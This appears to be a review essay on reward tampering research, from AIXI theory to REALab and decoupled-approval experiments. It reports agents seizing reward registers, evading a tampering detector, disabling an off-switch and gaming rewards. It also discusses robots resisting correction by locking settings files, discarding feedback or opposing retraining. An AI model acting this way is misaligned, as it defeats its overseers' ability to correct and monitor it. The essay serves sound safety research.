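Most attempts start from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. At each step AIXI sends out an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that turn its actions into percepts, and it discards those that contradict what it has seen. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. For each possible action, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes it will make the best choice after each one, and repeats this to the end of its horizon. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

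In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees a screen, presses buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI cannot even consider that possibility, because all its hypotheses are programs that a computer could run, and none of them can contain AIXI, which no computer can run.

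Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and the computer running it is in the same room. Critics have long suspected that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on the computer to see what happened. It can represent a world in which its percepts stop, and it would normally count that as zero reward from then on. But it has no hypothesis in which they stop because the anvil has destroyed the computer running it.

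Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself. People believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they mostly managed fine. An obvious explanation is that people feel pain, and engineers can supply an equivalent by fitting the robot with sensors that lower its reward when something damages it. AIXI would receive these signals long before it could interpret them, and it would learn to avoid whatever preceded them without being told what its body was.

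This is a decent practical answer, but pain may be substituting for the understanding the agent was supposed to have. People who cannot feel pain know they have bodies, yet some of them still blind themselves or lose limbs to sores they ignored. Engineers also have to decide where the sensors go. If the computer is in a cupboard down the corridor, sensors on the robot's arm won't register a blow to the computer. By placing the sensors, the engineers decide in advance which parts of the world the agent should protect. This is the same separation assumption, applied to the body instead of the goal.

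Another repair changes how AIXI treats its own past actions. Suppose engineers put electrodes in the computer so that the robot raises its left arm when AIXI has chosen the right. The usual version of AIXI treats this as if someone else had briefly chosen its action, which tells it nothing about how its environment works. The modified version ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen. If it can also see its arm, it can learn that interfering with a certain box, which is in fact its computer, stops the arm from following its choices, and infer that crushing the box would do so permanently. A proof shows that under any computable interference, this version earns as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment whose rules included the interference. The argument that it would therefore avoid dropping an anvil on its computer is informal, though. It assumes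 that the robot runs a very good approximation of AIXI and that engineers tamper gently with the computer before they give the robot anything heavy.

### The embedded agency programme

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The paper divides her difficulties into four problems and treats them as aspects of a single problem.

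In **decision theory**, the problem is how Emmy can compare actions when her own choice is a fact about the world she is reasoning about. Suppose she is offered $5 or $10. If she already knows that she will take the $5, the probability that she takes the $10 is zero, and calculating her expected payoff from the $10 means dividing zero by zero. An agent that reasons by proof can wrongly choose the $5. Suppose it takes the $5 whenever it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If it does take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because a false statement implies anything. By Löb's theorem, a long enough search will find such a proof, so the agent will take the $5.

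This has little to do with tampering in particular. The office robot does have to compare the plan it will follow with plans it won't, but a mistake of this kind could just as easily make it choose the wrong chair to move.

**Embedded world-models** concerns how an agent can represent a world bigger than itself. Most guarantees for learning by Bayes' rule assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. If none is, its beliefs may oscillate forever, or it may get causes and effects wrong. The current-RF proof concerns what the robot predicts, so a robot with bad predictions may damage its settings file without expecting to, even though its errors give it no motive to tamper.

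**Robust delegation** is the problem of how to hand a goal to something more capable than oneself, and it includes reward tampering. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who reward an agent by pressing a button. They then imagine building the button into the agent, as a box that works out what people would reward and punishes attempts to modify it. A capable agent that aims for a high output from the box will still try to take it over. The problem vanishes, they write, if the agent scores its plans with the box as it is now. Demski and Garrabrant, who have argued hardest for naturalised models, therefore approve of current-RF optimisation.

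They don't think having the agent learn its goal from people is enough. If a drug made people want only the drug, such an agent might hand it out to make its job easier. In their words, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." The commenter worried that reality has no labels, but this remark suggests that a label may show a capable agent what to attack.

**Subsystem alignment** concerns parts of an agent that work against one another. In a deliberately crude example, one part forms beliefs and another uses them to judge its own success. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may deceive the first, which amounts to input tampering inside a single agent. Everitt and Hutter handled this case by treating the planner and its world model as one agent, which assumes that the two don't conflict. Training may also produce a network that pursues a goal of its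 own, and querying the official reward function won't reveal that goal.

So only two of the four problems bear directly on tampering. Demski and Garrabrant would not see this as a shortcoming, since they say they are mostly not trying to connect particular problems with particular failures of AI systems.

### What happens when AIXI predicts its own actions

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its actions and percepts by the same rules, as one sequence. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter seem to have been the first to analyse it in detail. They call the result joint AIXI.

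They tested it in a very simple world with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept repeats the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the percepts it receives falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI does worse because its hypotheses must also account for the actions, so a hypothesis that gives high probability to the actions taken can gain weight even if it predicts percepts poorly.

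The beliefs leave some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that never print another symbol. Rescaling the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1 makes them converge on the right percepts in every deterministic world, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

The failure is also narrower than it sounds, because the proof treats the actions as if an opponent had picked them. AIXI's method of choosing actions is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the proof doesn't model how it chooses. Joint AIXI might never pick such a sequence of actions itself, and nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds. Even so, putting one more part of the agent into the world removed a guarantee that the cruder model had.

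Wyeth and Hutter also assess other people's repairs, and rate reflective AIXI highest. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary source of answers that no ordinary program could compute. The oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above a half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. With such an oracle, AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it. Wyeth and Hutter call this "excellent", but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the model implies about an agent improving itself.

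Self-AIXI works similarly. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and looks only one step ahead. Its designers simply required beliefs under which the policies it considers include an optimal one. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes furthest. In its most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

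### Later theorems about self-prediction

Reflective oracles have since produced stronger results. Agents that try to predict each other face a regress, because each must have beliefs about strategies that depend on the other's beliefs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Even when the agents don't know what game they are in, suitable learners approach a Nash equilibrium, so that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The same tools yield an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A program can approximate both the strategies and this agent by successive guesses that eventually settle, though it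 can't tell when the guesses are close.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions and percepts. They prove that an agent that favours simple universes cannot treat its own policy and the rest of the world as independent. A universe takes less code to describe when things in it share code, so the agent's actions are evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of the same program in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore each expect the other to match its choice, and cooperate.

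Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their model is far from practice. Their agent updates exact probabilities over one continuous lifetime, whereas developers train networks by making small adjustments on batches of short episodes. The agent may also wrongly believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and never discover the error because it never departs from the routine.

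These theorems make progress on self-reference, but they do not address tampering. In the model of Wyeth and colleagues, each agent receives reward as part of its percept and maximises it. Such an agent could understand itself perfectly and still prefer to seize the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter did the reverse, putting the goal inside the world and leaving the planner outside.

### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

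Everitt and Kumar later worked on the labelling problem themselves, in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper points out that modellers often just assume a causal diagram, and that a wrong diagram leads to a wrong safety analysis. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

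Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and on the icy floor it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenters then change one thing at a time and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

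| Mouse's choice | Original set-up | Cheese usually on the left (0.9) | Mouse usually slips (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The mouse switches to the left in both new set-ups, so its choice responds to the cheese and to the ice. To find out which it cares about for its own sake, the experimenters make its chance of cheese the same in every square. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to getting cheese. It responds to changes in how it gets cheese regardless of any further effect of the cheese, and stops only if its choice no longer makes any difference. The algorithm therefore labels the choice a decision and getting cheese a goal, although nobody labelled either beforehand.

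Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Agents choose optimally after every change the experimenters make, so they must know about the changes.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order.
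4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of what follows from them.
5. The experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like.

The first assumption fails when a person and a robot share a goal, and the algorithm then merges them into one agent. The second is hard to meet for trained systems. Most reinforcement learning policies stay fixed after training, so by this definition the agent is the training process, and experimenters would have to retrain the system after each change they make. For the office robot, they could train one copy with a settings file that it can rewrite and another with a locked file. If only the first copy learned to go to the computer, that would be good evidence that it went there to rewrite the file.

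Somebody still has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the modeller leaves out the true goal, the algorithm will label the goal's direct causes as goals instead. In the office, a modeller who listed the camera image but not the score calculated from it would conclude that the robot's goal is a certain image. Experiments can therefore replace the labels, but choosing what to measure still relies on the separation assumption. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a related method that gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no, but its measure may not hold under conditions other than those it was calculated for.

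The same work exposed a weakness in Everitt's diagrams. He and others had argued that a recommender system would have no incentive to shift its users' opinions if it aimed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers commonly build such a model from records of how users reacted to earlier recommendations. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the model would differ, and so would the system's policy, so the system is adapting to its influence on people. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the system adapts in this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis can be trusted only when the agent's decisions are the only part of the system that adapts to how other parts work, and they list the reward tampering paper among the applications that this puts in doubt.

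A settings file written once by an engineer meets the condition. A reward network trained on the manager's reactions to the robot probably doesn't, because different reactions would have produced a different network.

### What a demand for naturalisation can establish

None of these models is complete. Those that handle self-reference best take the reward as given, and the most complete one supports hardly any conclusions. Accepting results only from fully naturalized models would mean rejecting every result so far, including the proof that AIXI-like agents seize their own reward signal, which is one of the main reasons to worry about tampering. The fact that a model is not fully naturalized is therefore not enough reason to dismiss its results.

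It doesn't follow that any particular simplification is harmless. Someone has to put back what the model left out and see whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion of the 2019 result can change. Current-RF optimisation leaves people free to correct an agent only if the agent is TI-ignoring, meaning it plans as if it would always follow its present file. If the robot's planner is also part of the world, the robot may likewise plan as if it would always have its present planner. Then, as in the anvil problem, if the computer running the planner stands where a row of chairs should go, the robot will push it off the table and expect to carry on setting out chairs.

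A robot that predicts itself correctly will leave the computer alone. But it will also foresee what an edited file would make it do, which is why it locked the file against the manager in the earlier example. The designers would want its predictions to be right about the computer but wrong about the file, so they have to tell it which is the computer and which is the file.

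## Experiments in simulated worlds

Experimenters can train an agent by trial and error in a simulated world, without labelling the actions that affect its goal, and see what it does.

### Grids with a known trap

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small environments that illustrate safety problems. In each one, an agent moves a square at a time around a grid no larger than ten by ten. It learns from a reward function, but the researchers judge it by a separate performance function that it never sees. They trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each environment. Rainbow is an improved form of Q-learning, while A2C adjusts its policy based on the results of following it.

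The off-switch environment resembles the grids that Hudson later used. The agent has to pass through a square that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, but it can disable this square by taking a detour to press a button. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory of interruptions predicts for Q-learning.

In the whisky and gold environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and can pick up 5 more by drinking whisky on the way. Drinking changes the agent itself, making 90% of its later moves random exploratory ones. Rainbow drank the whisky, but avoided it when the researchers replaced its Q-learning rule with SARSA.

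Q-learning did well in one grid and badly in the other because it assumes it will behave ideally after each move, so it ignores the effects of being interrupted or drunk. The trade-off between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents thus appears in trained networks too. But both of Rainbow's results depended on programming details. It had to be set up to learn from the move it was forced to make during an interruption instead of the move it had chosen. When it learned from three steps at a time instead of one, it soon avoided the whisky.

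In two further environments, the agent can get reward it hasn't earned. In the boat race, the agent gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, and it can earn as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by completing laps. In the tomato garden, the agent gets reward for every tomato that looks watered, and standing in a square with a bucket makes all of them look watered. Leike and colleagues call both cases reward gaming, although the first is specification gaming and the second is input tampering. Both algorithms learned to cheat in both environments.

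A programmer could pass these tests by telling the agent to avoid buckets. Leike and colleagues say that an agent trained by looking at the hidden performance functions "would not constitute progress", because each function fits only its own grid. They want general solutions, such as a preference for reversible actions or a way to ask people for advice. They also note that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. An agent that ignores the bucket might still learn to smear its camera in a world without one.

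The tomato garden also has a deeper problem. The agent's observations and rewards would be the same if the bucket were a switch for a sprinkler that really watered everything, so the agent can't tell which is true.

### Why some assumption about corruption is necessary

A theorem from the same year shows that this difficulty is general. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds to the Markov decision process a corruption function that turns each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading of 1.

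Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any pattern of corruption is possible. Then every world the robot might be in has a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep every reading the same. For example, the shower might be worth 1 in a world where the sensor works and 0 in the mirror world, where the sensor is faulty. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it earns a true total of G over t steps in one world, it earns t − G in the other.

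Everitt and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how reward readings are corrupted, no strategy can do well in every possible world. They measure a strategy by how far it falls short of the best possible total reward in the world that suits it least. This shortfall is always at least half as large as the worst strategy's. Designers therefore have to assume something about how corruption works. For example, they might guarantee that readings are correct in the laboratory. Even then, the paper shows that an agent which reasons about possible corruption can still do almost as badly as possible.

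"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" finds it more promising to change where the agent gets its information. In one example, a robot's reward sensor fails in the shower. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn the shower's reward only by standing in it, when the sensor is wrong. If the robot could also learn about that reward from another room, it could compare the two readings. The paper calls this approach decoupled reinforcement learning.

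### Reward stored in blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) came much closer to testing the objection from 2019. The lead author, Ramana Kumar, had co-written the original post, and Everitt was again a co-author. They complain that in the gridworlds it is unclear how an agent trained on one reward function should learn to maximise another. Their own model separates two functions that reward usually combines. The true reward measures how well the agent did its task, and only the evaluators use it. Feedback is whatever the designers give the agent to learn from, such as scores, demonstrations or advice, and the agent can interfere with it.

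In a corrupt feedback Markov decision process, the agent takes an action at each step and may also send a query. A feedback provider, which stands for a human or automatic supervisor, answers the query. A corruption function then changes the answer before the agent receives it, in a way that can depend on the new state of the world, the query and the original answer. If the query is always "how good was the action I just took?", this is ordinary reinforcement learning with an unreliable reward.

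REALab is a three-dimensional simulation of this model in which the agent walks around collecting apples. It has no reward channel, and all feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in the same rooms as the apples. The main kind of register has a base block and an offset block, and stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. The simulator writes a number by moving the offset block, and the agent's learning algorithm reads it by comparing the positions of the two blocks.

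The agent can push, carry or throw either block. Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1, so the simulator puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 30, it reads a reward of 30, but only until the next write returns the block to its correct position. If it drags the base block to −30 instead, every later reading is 30 too high, because the simulator still places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Both effects follow from the ordinary physics of moving blocks, without a specially programmed tampering action.

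Kumar and colleagues describe three agents. An agent that learned from the change in its score went straight to the registers and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent that imitated a demonstrator collected apples and left the registers alone. The third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and picked the action with the best immediate rating. It collected apples until its route took it next to a register, then picked it up.

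These differences fit what each method optimises. But the imitator's good behaviour also depended partly on what its register held. In later tests, imitators that learned through registers earned about a quarter to a half of their usual reward, probably because chance collisions moved the blocks and gave them wrong demonstrations for the rest of the episode. An agent with no incentive to tamper can therefore still perform badly when its feedback is damaged.

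### What REALab does to the objection

The commenter wanted the actions that affect goals to be a messy subset of all the agent's actions, and in REALab they are. The agent gets apples by walking, turning and lifting, and it tampers the same way. It may even move a block by pushing something else into it. So the objection, as originally worded, does not rule out studying tampering by experiment.

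The remaining labels are attached to parts of the world. The designers connect the agent's learning algorithm to a particular pair of blocks and detect tampering by comparing the number the simulator wrote with the number the agent read. Kumar and colleagues admit they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with the register from one that fails to maintain it. With a human manager, there is also no record of the number she would have given without the robot's influence.

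REALab's creators call it a "valid but incomplete unit test", meaning that designers should be very wary of an agent that fails it but can't conclude that an agent that passes is safe. Most of its limitations make tampering less likely than it would be in practice. An agent can complete the tasks without noticing the registers, and when the researchers put them too far from the apples, it never discovered what they did. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to learn how its user reacts in order to help, and it can use the same knowledge to manipulate the user. The agents in REALab also can't alter their own code or memory. Botworld, an older simulation by Soares and Fallenstein, goes further by building agents and their surroundings from the same parts, but it is less suitable for training neural networks.

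Each register holds a single number, but current-RF optimisation requires the agent and the feedback provider to exchange a great deal of information. The method that started the dispute was therefore impractical to test on the platform, so the researchers tested a related idea instead.

### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, begin with an agent that learns from approval. A supervisor rates how desirable each action is overall, including its long-term effects. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent seeks the highest rating now and doesn't plan for later ones. It therefore has no reason to spend an hour preparing an opportunity to tamper, but it will still tamper if it can do so immediately.

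A supervisor could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent carried it out, so that no action could affect its own rating. But the agent would have to wait for a rating at every step. In decoupled approval, the agent instead draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

To see why this helps, suppose the office robot can either set out chairs, which the manager would honestly rate 1, or make a flattering speech, which she would honestly rate 0. The speech improves her mood so much that she adds 10 to her next rating. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, it gets 1 for chairs and 10 for a speech, so it learns to make speeches. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the one it takes, her good mood is as likely to raise the rating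 of chairs as the rating of speeches, and chairs still rate 1 point higher on average.

The proof is short. Write π(k) for the probability that the policy picks action k, and δ(k) for the supervisor's honest rating of it. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the observed rating times ∇log π(k), which is the direction that makes k more likely. If tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on the question, the expected change is

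E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the question separately from the action that causes c. Its second factor is

E[∇log π(k)] = Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption drops out, and on average the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from honest ratings. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering, and nobody has to list the actions that cause it.

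All this depends on c being the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and they name the kind of action that breaks it. A self-aggrandising action raises the rating of questions about that same action. The robot's speech might persuade the manager that speeches are what the hall needs, so that she adds 10 only when the question is about a speech. The following averages show what happens when the robot makes speeches half the time, and when it makes them one time in twenty:

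| How the robot gets its rating | Average rating for chairs | Average rating for speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the action it took | 1 | 10 |
| Asks separately; a speech raises every rating (half the time) | 6 | 5 |
| Asks separately; a speech raises only ratings of speeches (half the time) | 1 | 5 |
| Asks separately; a speech raises only ratings of speeches (one time in twenty) | 1 | 0.5 |

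In this example, training makes the robot give more speeches if it already gives them more than 10% of the time, and fewer if it gives them less often. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspected that decoupling might still work when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but did not prove it. If they are right, decoupling gives some protection against a tampering method that the agent has hardly tried, but very little against one it has already learned.

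### A failure that a causal diagram would miss

Uesato and colleagues also adapted the method to Q-learning, but it needed a correction. They built a tiny world with a good action, honestly rated 1, and a corrupting action, honestly rated 0, which added 10 to the next rating. Although the agent drew its actions and questions separately and the corruption didn't depend on the question, the simple version of the algorithm usually learned to prefer the corrupting action.

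This happened because the policy changes during training. When the agent mostly tampers, it also mostly asks about tampering, and ratings are inflated during those same periods. The question and the corruption are therefore correlated over the whole of training, although the question never causes the corruption. The remedy is to weight each answer in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. In 100 runs of each version from random starting points, the agent strongly favoured the good action in 98% of runs with decoupling and this correction, 15% with decoupling alone, and none without decoupling.

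This small result bears on Everitt's method. A causal influence diagram of a single step would show no path from the question to the corruption, so a researcher would conclude that the agent had no incentive to tamper. Everitt's diagrams describe the objective an agent maximises, while Uesato and colleagues studied how an algorithm changes a policy over time. They argue that one often can't tell from the feedback alone what an algorithm is optimising, because the corrected and uncorrected versions received the same kind of feedback and learned opposite things.

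### The results in three dimensions

The main test used a REALab task called Unlock Door. The agent can gather small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to take the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if a register's reading ever differed by more than 10 from the number written to it. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps.

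Uesato and colleagues used a neural network as the supervisor, taken from an agent that had learned the task with secure access to the true reward. The network's ratings of actions were based on their value for collecting apples and did not account for tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access to true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
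| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure access had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this figure and lost little reward. Uesato and colleagues doubted that corruption in REALab satisfied the assumption in their proof, so this result suggests that the method can tolerate some violation of the assumption.

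Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing ordinary reward with approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% with policy gradients. Decoupling cut it by another 12 percentage points. Decoupling also raised true reward by 0.3, but this is smaller than the differences between repeated runs, and each agent was run only twice. In a second 3D task, agents trained on approval tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling, probably because the supervisor there had learned to disapprove of tampering. The clearest evidence for decoupling itself comes from 1,000 randomly generated ten-state worlds. The decoupled agent earned at least 80% as much as its supervisor in all of them, while the agent without decoupling did so in 35%.

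The tampering detector caught every episode in which a previously unseen agent tampered. But an agent trained to avoid the detector's penalty learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that agents will hack whatever designers mark as the true source of value, and this agent got around a learned definition of tampering in much the same way. Decoupling is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't rely on recognising tampering.

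These experiments meet part of the commenter's challenge. Researchers took an idea from the theory of ideal agents, turned it into an algorithm that needed only a small change to standard training, and found that it reduced tampering where nobody had labelled the actions. The idea is related to the one Everitt defended in 2019, though not quite the same. Both prevent an action from affecting the standard by which the agent judges that action.

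The experiments provide little evidence about agents that plan. All the agents learned by trial and error, and a planner might find ways to tamper that random exploration would never find. The supervisor was also artificial and already knew how to do the task. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody took by imagining what would have followed, and might be tempted to try an action first and rate the outcome. *MONA* (2025), which develops a later method based on approval, points out that an overseer who carries out every plan to its end in the real world and scores it as usual has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. REALab also had no language, so no agent could do what the robot did with its speech.

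### A test closer to the original idea

REALab ran on one of DeepMind's internal simulators, so other researchers would have had to rebuild it to repeat the experiments. More recent work has returned to simpler worlds but tests something closer to current-RF optimisation. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) note that theorists had long discussed agents that judge changes by their current goals, but nobody had turned this idea into a practical method for standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

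Their agent learns a model of its reward and treats each surprising experience as a proposal to change its goal. In one environment, a version of Everitt's grid of rocks and diamonds, each rock gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent touches a switch, after which it appears to give 10. When the agent first sees this change, its reward model predicts −1 but the observed reward is 10. The agent then makes two temporary copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both using its current estimates of reward and long-term value. The copy trained on the new experience collects more rocks, so it scores worse, and the agent discards the experience.

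If these scores are never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, because the agent may overrate one copy by ε and underrate the other by ε. Nothing guarantees that ε is small, but in all seven test environments, with ten runs each, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Four of the environments were grids, including the tomato garden, and three were simulated robots with faulty sensors or hidden buttons. The same learning algorithms without the check learned to exploit the faults.

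When the researchers removed the forecasting check and froze the reward model after its initial training, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. This is encouraging for the 2019 idea of current-RF optimisation, because freezing the model is close to its simplest interpretation. But freezing failed badly where the model contained errors. In one run with a four-legged robot, the predicted reward rose far above anything the robot could earn, while its actual performance collapsed.

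The initial training also relies on the separation assumption. The agent needs some early experience without any hacking in it, or its reward model can't distinguish progress from cheating. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues built a safe version of each one with the trap removed, which required knowing what the trap was. In one grid, 300 steps in the safe version were enough, but without any the agent cheated like any other agent. The robots needed less help, because random movements rarely set off their faults. In the tomato garden, the researchers also had to supply a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes instead of the agent's view of them. This agrees with Everitt and Hutter's argument that current-RF optimisation alone doesn't prevent input tampering. In most of the environments, the agent could also simulate its copies using the true rules of the world, which a real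 robot would have to learn.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. If an agent in a boat race has already learned to value circling for bonus points, it will approve of experiences that lead to more circling. They add that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

The check would probably also block some honest corrections. Suppose the manager decides the hall has too many chairs and starts giving the robot −1 for each row it adds. The robot forecasts that learning from this would make it set out fewer chairs. That is worse by its present estimates, so it discards her feedback as it would a reading from a broken sensor. The robot is milder than the one that locked its settings file, because it does nothing to stop her from giving feedback, but she can no longer change its goal just by changing the reward.

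## Experiments on language models

Theorems about incentives assume an agent that tries to get reward, or would try if nothing stopped it. Training a neural network may not produce such an agent. This doubt matters especially for language models, which learn a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Alex Turner, who had questioned Holtman's claims about corrigibility, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't aim for reward. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, in which the training algorithm strengthens whatever in the network led to a rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded for putting away chairs, training strengthens its tendency to notice chairs and put them away, even if the robot has no concept of reward.

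The mathematics supports him up to a point. When a policy picks one of several plans, a typical policy-gradient update changes its preference for plan k, on average, in proportion to

π(k) × (R(k) − R̄),

where π(k) is the probability of picking the plan, R(k) is the plan's reward and R̄ is the policy's average reward. In the first office example, three hours of sweeping earned 2.752 and rewriting the settings file earned 20. If the robot nearly always sweeps and tries the rewrite once in a million episodes, the average push towards rewriting is about 17 × 0.000001, or 0.000017. A training run of 10,000 episodes will probably contain no rewrite at all. The large reward can't affect the robot until the robot happens to collect it.

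Turner adds that an agent that can foresee the effects of tampering may decide against it. A robot that has learned to care about chairs can predict that seizing the reward signal would train it to care about the signal instead, so it would put away fewer chairs. The robot is in effect doing current-RF optimisation, though nobody designed it to, because it judges the change by its existing values. But such a robot would also be TI-considering, so it would have a reason to stop people from retraining it.

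Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the opposite conclusion about an idealised, very capable planner. Their agent has to learn its goal from what it observes, and it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal reports on. If the manager sends a high reward when the hall looks good, the robot may conclude either that the hall pleased her or that sending the reward did, since every reward it has received fits both explanations.

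A planner that is unsure between them has a reason to experiment. Suppose the robot has 100 hours left and gets a reward of 0.6 an hour for arranging chairs. It thinks there is a 20% chance that only the signal matters, in which case it could send itself a reward of 1 every hour. Testing this would take one hour and bring no reward. If the robot never tries, it expects a total reward of 60. If it tries, and returns to the chairs if the trick fails, it expects 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 99 × 0.6 = 67.3. So it tries, and the trick works because the robot learns from whatever number arrives.

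The robot faces the same problem as in the mirror worlds of the last section, where no reading could show that the sensor was accurate. Current-RF optimisation avoids this problem by giving the agent the rule itself, but this agent doesn't have the rule. Cohen and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on a few assumptions. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

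The two arguments are largely about different agents. Cohen and colleagues' agent forms hypotheses about where reward comes from and uses them to plan, whereas Turner's accumulates habits. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would show which training methods produce each kind of agent. It also reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disputed Turner's view, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

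Turner has acknowledged that language models weaken one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent was unlikely to have thoughts about reward early enough in training for the algorithm to reinforce them. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks it more likely that a model will pursue reward directly, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this spontaneously.

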